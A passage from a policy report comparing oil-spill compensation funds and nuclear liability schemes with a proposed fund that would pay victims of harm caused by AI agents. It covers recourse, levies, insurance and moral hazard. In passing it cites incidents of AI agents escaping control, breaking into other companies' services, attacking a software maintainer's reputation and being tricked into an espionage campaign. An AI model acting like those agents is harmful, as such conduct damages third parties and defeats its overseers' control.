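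A state's response to an incident can become an issue when the state seeks recourse, as happened after the Torrey Canyon spill. The Prestige's owner and master asked a Spanish court to reduce the award, arguing that the Spanish state had contributed to the consequences of the spill, according to the CMI Database. A state that expects to seek recourse should record the reasons for its decisions when it makes them.

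### How much the IOPC Funds recover

Recourse has sometimes worked well. The first IOPC Fund recovered £20 million from the Milford Haven port authority after the Sea Empress spill. The authority was solvent, easy to identify and subject to British courts.

In the Hebei Spirit case the responsible company was also rich, but a Korean court let Samsung Heavy Industries, which operated the barge, cap its liability at 5.6 billion won. The Korea Times (2013) contrasted this with BP's $20 billion. The Fund and the shipowner's side went to court in China and obtained an order freezing Samsung's shares in two shipyards. Samsung eventually settled for $10 million, and the Fund was entitled to half, less its share of the legal costs, according to the IOPC Funds (2012). This was about 4% of the most the Fund could have had to pay for the spill.

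Other attempts have recovered nothing. In 1999 member states dropped a case against a shipowner because the chance of recovery was "extremely small" (IOPC Funds, 1999). The Fund also sued the owner and insurer of the Nesa R3, a tanker that sank off Oman in 2013, and then learned that neither had assets. It considered withdrawing, but its lawyers said that withdrawing would also require a hearing, so it let the case continue.

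The 1992 Fund's revenue for 2025 was £67.8 million, almost all of it contributions from oil companies. The published figures list nothing from recourse lawsuits, but they include £740,000 from an insurer under a voluntary agreement by which owners of small tankers refund part of what the Fund pays. Money is much easier to collect under an agreement signed before a spill than through a lawsuit begun after it. On this record, an AI fund that expected to recover half of its spending would be optimistic unless compulsory insurance or similar agreements were already in place.

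### Compensating AI victims without proof of fault

The best-known academic proposal, *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021), would leave liability law mostly alone and add "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. Courts generally limit liability to harm that somebody could have foreseen, but some machine-learning systems behave in ways that nobody could have foreseen, so a victim could have a real loss and no successful claim. The paper argues that extending strict liability to all AI would discourage useful development.

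A compensation scheme would pay victims when a lawsuit had little or no chance of success, or would be too expensive or complicated. Victims would file a claim explaining why they should receive an award, and could appeal. Those who accepted an award would give up the right to sue. Erdélyi and Erdélyi take this procedure from Tracy Pearl, who proposed a fund for people hurt by self-driving cars. Pearl's fund would compensate deaths and injuries in full, and manufacturers that joined would have to share data and help improve their designs.

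The proposal was not written for cases where the operator is unknown, although its clause about complicated lawsuits could cover them. Its main weakness as a way to pay victims before assigning responsibility is its foreseeability test, because courts can take years to decide what an AI developer could have foreseen. It would be simpler to require proof that some AI system caused the loss.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi also describe the usual objections to schemes that pay without proof of fault, which are that they encourage carelessness and often pay only part of the loss. A scheme can correct for this by varying awards with the circumstances or by suing whoever was at fault, but it then has to investigate causes, which it was supposed to avoid, and loses its advantage in speed and cost. Critics therefore want these schemes to supplement the courts, not replace them.

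The oil funds pay victims without waiting to recover the money from those responsible, which largely answers the point about speed but not the one about cost. In the Prestige case, the 1992 Fund and its lawyers have had to handle the slow inquiry into causes. Another objection is that accountability suffers, because victims who accept money and give up their claims may never learn what happened. It would be better for a fund to take over their claims, as the 1992 Fund does, so that somebody still has a reason to investigate.

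An AI compensation fund could model its rules of proof on the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which since 1988 has paid people injured by certain vaccines without asking whether the maker was at fault. An official table lists injuries and a time window for each. If a listed injury appears within its window, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. The fund could similarly presume that an agent caused a loss of data on a server if the loss occurred within, say, a day of the agent's last recorded command there. However, many vaccine cases involve injuries outside the table, and experts can argue over these for years.

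The European Union's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim has to prove a defect but not fault, and a court can presume the defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The victim still needs a company to sue. Where none is liable or the liable one is insolvent, the directive allows member states to compensate people through a national scheme, preferably not funded with public money, but doesn't oblige them to create one.

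### Which AI losses a fund could accept

The manual's tests would work for many AI losses with little change, because a repair bill is much the same whatever caused the damage. They would be hardest to apply to kinds of harm that oil rarely causes.

| Loss | Possible rule for an AI fund |
|---|---|
| Stopping and investigating the incident | Pay reasonable costs, judged on what responders knew at the time |
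| Damaged data and machines | Pay for restoration to an equivalent standard, not for upgrades |
| Income lost when the claimant's own systems failed | Pay on the basis of accounts from earlier months |
| Income lost when a supplier's systems failed | Pay only if the claimant depended on that supplier and had no ready substitute |
| Death or injury | Pay fixed amounts from a published scale |
| Damage to reputation | Pay for measurable losses and the cost of getting false material removed |
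| Stolen trade secrets | Exclude at first, because nobody can value them reliably |
| Ransom payments | Exclude, so that the fund does not finance criminals |

Losses that reach victims through a supplier could easily be the largest group of claims. After the Change Healthcare attack, a clinic that used no other payment company would have had a strong claim under this rule, while a café that lost business because the clinic sent staff home would not. Oil spill experts consider how close a claimant was to the spill, but in a computer network, how much the claimant depended on the affected supplier is a better guide.

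The rule on reputation would still leave Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer, with almost nothing, because he has reported no loss of income. Paying for distress would attract a vast number of small claims that are hard to check. A free service to get such posts taken down would probably help people like him more than a payment.

### Which party to presume responsible

A presumed payer should be easy to find, able to pay and able to prevent the next incident. Shipowners, the presumed payers under the oil treaties, meet these conditions fairly well because ships are registered and carry insurance certificates. For an AI agent, different companies meet different conditions.

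The operator, who gave the agent its task, usually has the most control over it, but operators can be anonymous, poor or criminal. The vendor of a hosted model is easier to identify once somebody finds its logs, and large vendors can pay. A vendor may still have done nothing wrong, as when attackers tricked the model in the Claude Code espionage campaign. The maker of a freely downloadable model may have no connection with the people running it.

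One workable order would be for the operator to pay first, if anyone identifies it within, say, 30 days and it has insurance or assets. Otherwise, the vendor whose hosted model did the damage would pay up to a cap and could then try to recover the money from the operator. The fund would pay when neither is available, or when the agent ran on a downloaded model. This would give vendors a financial reason to know their customers, while the cap would limit what they pay for other people's crimes.

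In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could have received a designation on 20 July 2026, when it said that its agents were probably responsible. If the American oil spill rules had applied, it would have had until early August to advertise a claims process. The smaller services that its agents had entered could then have filed claims before anyone settled who was legally at fault.

Vendors would object that paying looks like admitting fault, so the law should state that neither paying a claim nor failing to contest a designation is evidence of liability. A harder objection is that several companies' models may have contributed to the harm, as with the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Those companies could split the bill equally until somebody proves a fairer division. This would be crude, but the victim would not have to work out the shares.

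### The records that recourse needs

To get its money back, a payer has to prove the connection from the damage to particular commands, from the commands to a session with a model, from the session to an account, and from the account to a person or company. No single party holds all of this evidence.

| Record | Who holds it | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Network and system logs, with exact times | The victim and its hosting company | Damage to commands |
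| Prompts, outputs and calls to outside tools | The model's vendor | Commands to a session |
| Log-ins, payments and identity checks | The vendor | A session to an account holder |
| The instructions and permissions given to the agent | The operator | The account holder to a decision |
| Work notes and invoices | The responders | The response to its cost |

Responders often neglect the last row. The Claims Manual calls good record keeping the key to recovering costs, and invoices and wage records alone are not enough. A claim should explain who did what, when, where and why, what they used and how much it cost. A short entry in a shared log every few hours would supply most of this.

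An agent identifier would make the middle of the chain easier to prove. An agent would present this code when using another company's service, ideally with a digital signature that others cannot forge. Ships have a similar identifier, the IMO number, which stays with a hull when its name, flag or owner changes. The search for the Gulfstream's owner shows the limits of such schemes, because false ownership papers can hide the owner even when the vessel is accurately recorded. Somebody would have to check who was behind each identifier. Criminals would leave it off, but services could respond by giving unidentified agents less access.

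Logs may also be deleted before anyone sues. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but an ordinary oil claimant has three years, and the Fund sued over the Prestige nearly ten years after the ship sank. However, asking every vendor to keep every conversation for six years would create a huge store of private material for thieves and governments to go after.

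A compromise is to keep the bulky, sensitive content for months and a small index for several years. The index would hold times, account numbers and a digital fingerprint of each session, used to check later whether a surviving copy is genuine. Vendors that received a first-day request to preserve logs would have to keep the full content from the relevant days.

### Learning from an incident without protecting the culprit

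Other companies need to know within days how an agent escaped, so that they can close the same gap. The staff who know work for the company that may have to pay, and its lawyers will tell them to say as little as possible. If an investigator promises to protect staff who talk, victims may lose evidence they need in court.

Aviation deals with this by running separate inquiries. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, claimants suing for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash. They can use the facts its investigators collected, and can obtain the wreckage, maintenance records and other evidence by the normal legal routes.

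Singapore did something similar after the Marine Honour spill. Its Transport Safety Investigation Bureau examined the collision, while the 1992 Fund pursued the owner and insurer of the dredger that had hit the tanker. The Fund told its member states in November 2025 that the bureau's investigation did not alter its approach to the claim. The inquiry and the claim could proceed at the same time, partly because nobody disputed which ships had collided.

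This arrangement would be harder to maintain after an AI incident, because the suspect company decides whether to admit investigators. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research in, and California sued the company less than three months after the two groups published. Other developers may conclude that admitting outsiders is risky. A law that kept investigators' opinions out of court and protected individual employees who spoke to them would reduce that risk.

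Like the rule for a vendor's own incident report, this protection should not cover the logs. Otherwise a company could hand its worst evidence to the safety investigators and then claim it was confidential. One safeguard is to make two copies of the relevant records on the first day, give one to the safety team, and leave the other sealed with a neutral custodian until a court or the fund asks for it. Engineers could then study the incident and publish a warning within a week without anyone worrying that they had altered the evidence.

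Protection can also cost victims money, because they may have to pay for a second expert opinion if they can't use the first in court. This is a nuisance for a large hospital group, but it could end a small clinic's case. If a fund has already paid the clinic and taken over its claim, the fund can pay for the second expert.

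## Who pays into the fund and how much

The 1992 Fund recovers little money through lawsuits, so it depends on contributions from companies that receive oil by sea. These companies must contribute even if none of their oil has ever spilled. An AI fund would need a similar group of payers, which would be harder to find because a few companies earn most of the money from the leading models.

### How the 1992 Fund raises its money

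According to the IOPC Funds (2025), a company or public body has to contribute if it received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude oil and heavy fuel oil in a member state in a calendar year. The Fund counts oil each time it comes off a ship into storage, even if it came from another port in the same country, so the same oil can count twice. Transfers from ship to ship do not count.

Governments report each receiver's tonnage every year, and the Fund invoices the companies directly. A government owes nothing itself unless it has volunteered to pay on their behalf. Everyone pays the same price per tonne:

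**Contribution = (total levy ÷ total tonnes received in member states) × the company's own tonnes**

The money goes into separate accounts. The General Fund covers running costs, working capital and the first SDR 4 million (about £4.1 million) of each incident's cost. If an incident costs more, the member states open a Major Claims Fund for it. Each company's contribution to that account depends on how much oil it received in the year before the incident, in states that were members on the day it happened. Companies therefore still owe contributions for an earlier spill if their country leaves, but not for spills that happened before it joined.

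In November 2025 the member states approved levies of £34.5 million, due by 1 March 2026. The last column shows the bill for a company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years.

| Account | Levy | Year of oil receipts | Total tonnes | Price per tonne | Bill for 10 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Fund | £8 million | 2024 | 1,445 million | 0.55p | £55,355 |
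| Marine Honour | £15 million | 2023 | 1,441 million | 1.04p | £104,126 |
| Bow Jubail | £6.5 million | 2017 | 1,547 million | 0.42p | £42,006 |
| Princess Empress | £5 million | 2022 | 1,446 million | 0.35p | £34,586 |
| Total | £34.5 million | | | 2.36p | £236,073 |

At the combined rate, a supertanker's delivery of two million barrels, or roughly 270,000 tonnes, would cost its receiver about £6,400. The American oil tax that lapsed at the end of 2025 would have come to $180,000 on the same delivery. Even the first levy for the Prestige, £75 million due in March 2004, was 5.5p a tonne, well under 0.1% of the price of crude.

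The Fund invoiced 261 contributors in 2025 for a little over £62 million in total. Receivers in India, Japan, South Korea, Italy and the Netherlands took in half of the oil on which contributions are based. Another 38 member states recorded none of this oil in 2024, according to the IOPC Funds. Trinidad and Tobago was one of them, so its companies owe nothing for that year to the fund that is paying for the Gulfstream spill.

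### Late levies, refunds and missing reports

The member states decide on a levy when they expect to need the money, which may be long after the spill. Dutch courts took until March 2023 to settle whether the Bow Jubail, which leaked fuel in 2018, counted as a ship under the Civil Liability Convention. The first levy was due in March 2024, and companies paid according to how much oil they had received in 2017. The same approach would work badly for AI, where a developer that was large seven years ago may no longer exist.

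The General Fund pays early claims until the Fund collects a levy. After the Gulfstream spill in February 2024, contributors did not have to pay into that incident's own account until March 2025.

The member states sometimes levy more than an incident requires. They levied £41 million for the Agia Zoni II, a small tanker that sank near Piraeus in 2017, and about £29 million was still in the account at the end of 2025. Once an incident closes, contributors get back what is left, with interest. Contributors paid £118 million for the Erika and got £51 million back in 2012 and 2014. The delay matters little to a large oil company but would be harder on a start-up.

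By November 2025, companies had paid 99.58% of everything the Fund had ever levied, according to the IOPC Funds' *The November 2025 sessions of the governing bodies* (2025). Governments are less reliable about reporting tonnage. Thirty reports for 2024 were overdue then, and two states had never submitted one despite many years of membership.

The Director can now invoice companies on estimated tonnage when a government has not reported. If a state's reports or its companies' contributions are two years late, the Fund also withholds payment on that government's own claims. This rule applied to 16 states at the end of 2025. It doesn't affect claims from fishermen or hotels, who have no control over the reports or contributions. An AI fund could copy both measures, since developers would also have reasons to undercount.

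### What shipowners agreed to add

Small tankers had low liability caps, and oil receivers objected to paying the shortfall when one caused a large spill. In October 2005 the Fund's member states gave up trying to rewrite the treaties. Many of them relied on an offer from shipowners to split the overall cost of claims equally with the receivers.

Gard's *Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement 2006* (2006), a circular from a Norwegian P&I club to its members, sets out the two contracts that followed:

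- Under the Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA), owners of tankers of up to 29,548 tons refund the 1992 Fund for what it pays between the treaty limit, which can be as low as SDR 4.51 million, and SDR 20 million.
- Under the Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA), owners of tankers of any size refund half of whatever the Supplementary Fund pays.

Victims still claim from the Fund in the usual way. The Fund can sue to enforce both agreements, and the P&I clubs insure the refunds. Most owners join automatically as a condition of their insurance, and STOPIA covered 7,814 ships by November 2025.

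The Solar 1, a 998-ton tanker, sank in the Philippines in August 2006, and claimants received about £12.3 million. Under the treaty alone, the Fund would have paid more than half of that. Because of STOPIA, the shipowner's side is likely to bear all of it.

The contracts included a rule for correcting an unequal split. The shipowners' insurers periodically add up what each side has paid. Under the 2006 text, they may adjust the contracts if either side has paid more than 55% of the cost, and must do so if it has paid more than 60%. Some evidence supported the choice of an equal split. The Fund's secretariat recalculated the claims from 1978 to 2003 as if the new limits and contracts had applied, and found that shipowners would have paid 51%.

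The first review, in 2016, found that shipowners had borne 86%. They took no corrective action because the Hebei Spirit claims were still open, as the insurers' representative reminded member states in November 2025 (IOPC Funds). The next review covers claims from February 2016 to February 2026, and the insurers planned to present it to the Fund's regular sessions in 2026. An AI version of the rule should say how to count open claims, because a large incident nearly always leaves some open for years, and somebody could always argue that it is too early to rebalance.

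Tankers outside the main group of insurers are mostly outside these agreements too. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPC Funds* puts the "dark fleet" that carries sanctioned oil at 600 to 1,100 ships, many with doubtful insurance or none. If one of them spills oil and nobody can make its owner pay, oil receivers cover the cost. Downloadable models could create the same problem for an AI fund, because companies that sell access to their models would pay for damage done by people who contribute nothing.

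### What an AI fund could charge for

Tonnes of oil are a good basis for a levy because terminals already measure them and more oil at sea means more risk of a spill. No measure of AI is both as readily available and as closely tied to risk.

| Levy base | Main advantage | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI models and services | Auditors already check it | Free models, internal use, and AI bundled into other products |
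| Computing used in training | Roughly follows how capable a model is | Harm from small models, and years of use after training ends |
| Usage, in text processed or hours that agents run | Closest to tonnes of oil received | Models that people run on their own machines |
| Computing capacity that cloud companies rent out | Includes downloaded models on rented servers | Private machines; it would also charge for work unrelated to AI |

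OpenAI did not sell the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would have added nothing to a levy on revenue. A levy on training would have counted the model, but a levy on usage would have done so only if the rules covered a company's own experiments as well as its customers' work.

One drawback of basing contributions on training is that a company pays once for a model that may then run for years in millions of copies. Another is that regulators would depend on the developer's own figures.

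Usage tracks exposure better, but it is hard to measure. Vendors count tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and each vendor splits text differently. Some models also write long hidden reasoning before they answer, so the same job can use ten times as many tokens with one vendor as with another.

Revenue looks like the best starting point for setting each company's levy, mainly because tax authorities and auditors can check it. The rules would need an additional charge for AI that companies use internally, perhaps based on what the computing cost. They would also need to stop companies from moving AI income into a bundled product, such as an office suite. Some error in measuring AI income is acceptable if the levy is small, but a large levy would give companies a strong reason to exploit it.

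### A levy worked through

The 1992 Fund bases its General Fund levy on oil received the previous year, so an AI fund that copied it in 2026 would use 2025 revenue. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13.1 billion and Anthropic's was about $4.5 billion. Companies such as Google and Microsoft do not publish comparable figures for their models, so the example assumes $7.4 billion for all other companies and a total of $25 billion.

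Suppose the fund builds the $54 million response reserve suggested earlier by raising $18 million a year for three years, and also needs $9 million a year of new money to keep it going. It would raise $27 million a year for the first three years and $9 million a year after that. The last column shows a single $1 billion charge after a large incident.

| Payer | 2025 revenue | Levy in years 1 to 3 | Levy from year 4 | Charge after a large incident |
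|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | $14.1 million | $4.7 million | $524 million |
| Anthropic | $4.5 billion | $4.9 million | $1.6 million | $180 million |
| All others (assumed) | $7.4 billion | $8.0 million | $2.7 million | $296 million |
| Total | $25 billion | $27 million | $9 million | $1 billion |
| Share of revenue | | 0.108% | 0.036% | 4% |

If a vendor passed on the annual levy in full, a $20 monthly subscription would cost two cents more. The levy pays only for early response work, so compensation would have to come from the larger charge or another source.

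The choice of year matters a great deal because the industry is growing so fast. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Under the 1992 Fund's rule for major incidents, companies would split the bill for a disaster in the summer of 2026 according to their revenue in 2025, when OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic. Using the four quarters before the incident would be fairer.

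Two companies pay 70% of the total in every column. The Supplementary Fund had a milder version of this concentration in 2006, when Japan reported 31.64% of the fund's contributing oil. A temporary rule limited any one state to 20% of the levy, so companies elsewhere made up the difference and paid almost twice as much per tonne as Japanese companies. The rule ended in 2010, once the membership had grown enough.

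The same cap would shift part of the levy here onto smaller developers, which can least afford it. If no company could pay more than 20%, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay 40% between them. The other companies would pay 60% of the levy on 30% of the revenue, twice the rate they would pay without the cap.

Adding more payers would work better. Large business customers could contribute to an AI fund, just as oil receivers pay alongside shipowners for oil spills. The fund could charge any customer that spends more than $10 million a year on AI, for example. Some banks, retailers and hospital chains would complain about having to pay directly when they already pay through higher prices. But their contributions would continue if a vendor failed, which matters most after a disaster.

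### Charging before or after a disaster

The 1992 Fund raises most of its compensation money after an oil spill, and the Supplementary Fund relies on this approach even more. The Supplementary Fund keeps about £1 million of working capital and has levied contributions only twice, £1.4 million in 2006 and £1.5 million in 2017, and it refunded £830,000 of the first levy. Yet it can add up to SDR 547 million to what the 1992 Fund pays for a single spill. Charging afterwards means companies don't have to leave money idle for decades and politicians aren't tempted to spend it on something else.

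Collecting money after a disaster works for oil because there are many payers and a spill barely affects their business. An AI disaster could harm the payers' own business if customers leave, regulators suspend models and investors stop lending. A charge of $10 billion, enough to cover another NotPetya, would take 40% of the payers' assumed revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more than they earned in 2025, so they would have had to borrow the money.

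If the company that caused the harm fails, the others would have to pay a larger share of their revenue. Without OpenAI, the remaining companies in the example have $11.9 billion in revenue. The $1 billion charge would rise from 4% to 8.4% of the paying companies' revenue, and a $10 billion charge would take 84%.

Collecting all the money in advance is hardly better. Raising $10 billion within ten years would require collecting $1 billion a year from the start, before anyone knew whether such an incident would happen.

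A mixture is more realistic. The companies would pay a small levy every year to fund the response to incidents, and the fund could charge them more after an incident, up to a fixed share of their revenue each year. With a limit of 1%, the companies in the example would pay $250 million a year and cover a $1 billion incident in four years, ignoring interest. Governments could lend the fund the money in the meantime so that victims did not have to wait. At $250 million a year, a $10 billion incident would take 40 years to pay off, so the fund would need either a higher limit or a ceiling on what it promised to pay.

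### Making other AI companies share the loss

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, a 2025 article on the legal site Lawfare, proposes a way of charging companies after a catastrophe. The company responsible would first pay as much as it could, and the other developers of the most advanced models would share the rest. If a company caused $20 billion of damage and could pay only $8 billion, the other developers would together owe the remaining $12 billion.

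This is meant to give every developer a financial stake in how careful the others are. Developers can judge one another's safety work better than most outsiders can, so they might share methods, set common standards and put pressure on a reckless competitor.

There is some evidence from the nuclear industry that companies will check one another's safety if they share the cost of accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they send experienced staff to inspect one another's plants. They were already required to share the cost of a serious accident, though fear of stricter regulation probably influenced them at least as much.

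Sharing losses among developers can seem unfair, since a careful developer pays for a careless one. It would also be hard to put into practice, because developers keep their methods secret and competition law limits what they may agree on. Since each would bear only part of the loss, each might leave monitoring to the others. The proposal also assumes that somebody has identified the responsible company, so it could refill the fund after a response but could not provide the money needed at the start.

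### Indemnity fees priced by risk

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. AI developers would have to join a public programme covering catastrophic losses and pay a fee based on how dangerous their systems were.

Some catastrophes would bankrupt any company that caused them, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies little reason to guard against them. An annual fee could influence a company's behaviour before anything went wrong. If experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at one in a thousand per year, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million a year. Halving that chance would save the company $50 million a year.

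Nobody has accident records from which to calculate such chances, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own staff, and reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts give their own answers and predict how others will answer, and they earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy. The government would spend the fees on safety research, giving extra matching money to projects that many developers supported.

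The scheme ties the fee to danger, which none of the levy bases in the table does well. But the fee is only as accurate as the survey. If the experts put the risk at one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the same company would owe $1 billion and would challenge the figure. Developers' staff would also know that high estimates cost their employer money. An international fund could start with something cruder, such as three published risk classes with different rates. A model's class would depend on whether outsiders had tested it and whether its developer kept proper logs.

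### An AI superfund

The American Superfund, created in 1980, cleans up sites contaminated with hazardous waste. It combines taxes on industry with very strict liability. The government can clean a site at once and then make any company that contributed waste pay the whole bill, leaving that company to recover shares from the others. If the government can't find a solvent company that contributed waste, the fund pays.

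An AI superfund like this would be close to a respond-first arrangement. A tax on AI companies would finance the response, and the government could then bill any developer, host or operator that played a substantial part in the incident. Victims and taxpayers would gain, but small operators might face bills far larger than their share of the harm. The original Superfund also led to years of lawsuits among companies over who had dumped what.

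The US Superfund program shows the risk of financing a fund with taxes that can expire. Congress let its main taxes expire at the end of 1995, and the fund had used up its accumulated balance by 2003. General taxpayers then covered most of the cost until Congress restored the tax on chemicals in 2021 and the tax on petroleum in 2022.

### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets up layers of coverage for accidents at American nuclear plants. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, every reactor operator in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor, with no more than about $25 million of that due in any one year. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to nearly $16 billion. Congress has promised to decide what to do about any damage beyond that.

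Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, and a yearly limit on their payments protects them from bankruptcy. No accident has ever required those payments. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, all within the first layer. They opened an office near the plant within days and advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, long before any court considered fault.

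| Layer | Oil tankers | American nuclear plants | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Shipowner's insurer, with STOPIA for small tankers | $500 million of insurance per site | The responsible company, with compulsory insurance |
| Second | 1992 Fund, financed by oil receivers | Up to $166 million per reactor from all operators | Annual levy, plus a capped charge after an incident |
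| Third | Supplementary Fund, half refunded under TOPIA | Whatever Congress decides | Credit from governments, up to a stated ceiling |

The amounts used in the nuclear industry would be hard to apply to AI companies. Ten AI companies would each have to promise about $1.6 billion to match the second layer of nuclear coverage. Some AI developers depend on investors, whereas many reactor owners are regulated utilities with steady customers. The law would also have to require proof that the companies could pay, such as a bank guarantee.

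In its early decades the Act included a federal indemnity, for which operators paid $30 a year per megawatt of a reactor's heat output. A large reactor of 3,000 megawatts paid $90,000 whatever its safety record. Trout wants to avoid this sort of flat fee. Critics of Price-Anderson also describe its limit on liability as a hidden subsidy, because plants do not pay for the worst accidents they could cause. An AI fund with a similar limit would invite the same criticism.

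### Compulsory insurance and what insurers will cover

Trout's second paper from 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies the first layer of the nuclear model to AI. The developer of a leading AI model would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that caused or could easily have caused a catastrophe, and would have to insure against them. Insurers would have money at stake and could inspect the developer, demand improvements and lobby for better rules, as nuclear insurers do.

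Insurers have so far been wary of covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but feared that a single fault in a widely used model would cause thousands of losses at once.

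Some insurers cover AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's began backing a policy for losses from AI errors. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for newer AI risks, though others familiar with the policy put the figure much lower.

A law that required each large developer to carry $10 billion of insurance would therefore probably fail, because nobody would sell that much. A requirement of perhaps $100 million seems within reach, and it could rise as insurers gained experience. That amount would still pay for most incidents with response costs like those described earlier. The requirement would not reach people who run downloaded models anonymously, so their victims would depend on the fund.

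### When paying first makes people careless

The strongest economic objection to this arrangement is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. A company that expects the fund to pay for damage caused by its AI agent may spend less on containing the agent, and a hospital may postpone buying backups. Responders may do more work than necessary because the fund has money and needs the work done quickly.

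In May 2025 a court in Piraeus voted four to three to convict three people over the sinking of the tanker Agia Zoni II: the ship's master, the manager of the company that owned it, and the managing director of one of the firms paid to clean up the oil. Prosecutors had argued that the crew sank the ship deliberately. The court gave the three suspended sentences of 12 years, and they have appealed. According to Comité Maritime International, claims for clean-up and wreck removal came to €83.5 million, and lawyers advised the Fund that it had to compensate innocent victims whatever the cause. A Greek court has suspended the convicted contractor's claims against the shipowner's limited liability fund until the criminal case is over.

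A fund that pays first can still refuse payment to someone who caused the harm, but it may have already paid them some money before anybody suspects them. An AI fund should use responders it has approved in advance and, as soon as it identifies the operator or the vendor, check that the responders have no connection with them.

The usual answer to the objection is recourse, in which the fund reclaims its payments from those liable. The record of the oil funds gives this answer only modest support. After the tanker Alfa I sank near Piraeus in 2012, the Fund tried to reclaim about €5.3 million from an insurer that went into liquidation. By late 2025 it had won in the Greek Supreme Court, and the liquidator had found buyers for two of the insurer's buildings for about €575,000 in total. Solvent companies can also limit what they owe. The owner of the dredger that hit the Marine Honour has capped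 its liability at about £19 million, while oil receivers have had to contribute £45 million for that spill. Recourse probably deters large, identifiable companies but hardly anyone else.

Fees based on risk would deter more, because a company pays them every year whether or not it gets caught. The 1992 Fund doesn't adjust its fees for risk, so a receiver pays the same price per tonne whether its oil arrives in a new tanker or an old one. Most of the pressure for safety therefore comes from port inspections and from P&I clubs, which can raise premiums or refuse a ship. An AI fund with a flat levy would also depend on regulators and insurers, and both are weaker for AI than for tankers.

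Making the responsible company bear a first loss, meaning damage up to a set amount, also encourages precautions, but the amount has to be large. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million incident from 10% to 4%. The measure is worth buying because it prevents an expected $3 million of damage a year. If the fund covers all the damage, the company saves nothing by buying it. If the company bears the first $20 million, the measure saves it 6% of that, or $1.2 million a year, which is less than the measure costs. The company saves money overall only if the first loss is above about $33 million. A smaller first loss would work if the fund also cut the annual fee of a company that took the precaution. With a $20 million first loss, the cut would have to be at least $800,000.

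The fund can pay victims before the company pays its first loss and then bill the company for it, as the 1992 Fund does with the owners of small tankers under STOPIA. If nobody ever identifies the company, the other contributors bear that loss, so they will want to know how often this happens.

Moral hazard is a weaker objection to the fund for the very largest disasters. A company with $5 billion of assets that causes $50 billion of damage loses everything whether or not a fund exists, so the fund changes only what happens to the victims. The problem is more serious for incidents of a few million dollars, where the company could have paid and the fund might pay instead. For these, the fund should bill any company it identifies for the full cost, and bear the cost itself only when it can't find a responsible party or that party can't pay.

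## Getting states and companies to join

A fund can charge only companies that volunteer or whose governments have joined it. After the Torrey Canyon spill, companies acted first, and governments took most of the 1970s to put treaties in place. Since then, they have agreed on some international arrangements within months and left others unfinished for decades, depending largely on how much money the members had to promise.

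### Tanker owners go first

Seven oil companies, including Shell, Esso and British Petroleum, owned much of the oil that moved by sea and ran a large part of the tanker fleet. In January 1969, 22 months after the wreck, they and other tanker owners settled the text of a voluntary agreement called TOVALOP. An owner whose ship spilled oil would clean it up or repay a government's reasonable clean-up costs, up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage, and nobody had to prove fault. ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018) records that the agreement took effect that October, once owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined. Six months later the share was 80%. By 1977 it was 98% of the fleet outside the communist countries, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977).

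Tanker owners had practical reasons to join TOVALOP. The P&I clubs agreed to insure the new liability, and some ports would not admit a tanker without a TOVALOP certificate. Owners probably also wanted to avoid a different law in every coastal state.

In 1971 the owners of oil cargoes added a second layer of compensation, a contract called CRISTAL. By the early 1980s the shipowner's layer paid up to $16.8 million for a spill, and CRISTAL raised the total to $36 million. But CRISTAL paid only after a claimant had tried every other source. It took 29 months on average to settle, against about eight for the international fund, according to the US Coast Guard's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Possible U.S. Adherence to Two International Conventions* (1983). It also covered only cargoes that members had entered, so it paid nothing when the tanker Burmah Agate burned off Texas in 1979 with a cargo that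 had not been entered. Victims had little recourse, because CRISTAL had obligations only to the member oil companies under its *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*.

The two treaties took effect in 1975 and 1978, but countries were slow to join them, and the voluntary schemes kept going until 20 February 1997. A month later, *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1997) quoted an insurance firm's warning that it might take several spills to learn who would pay in countries outside the treaties. An industry scheme for AI could avoid this uncertainty by staying in force in each country until that country joins something better.

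### Why the United States built its own fund

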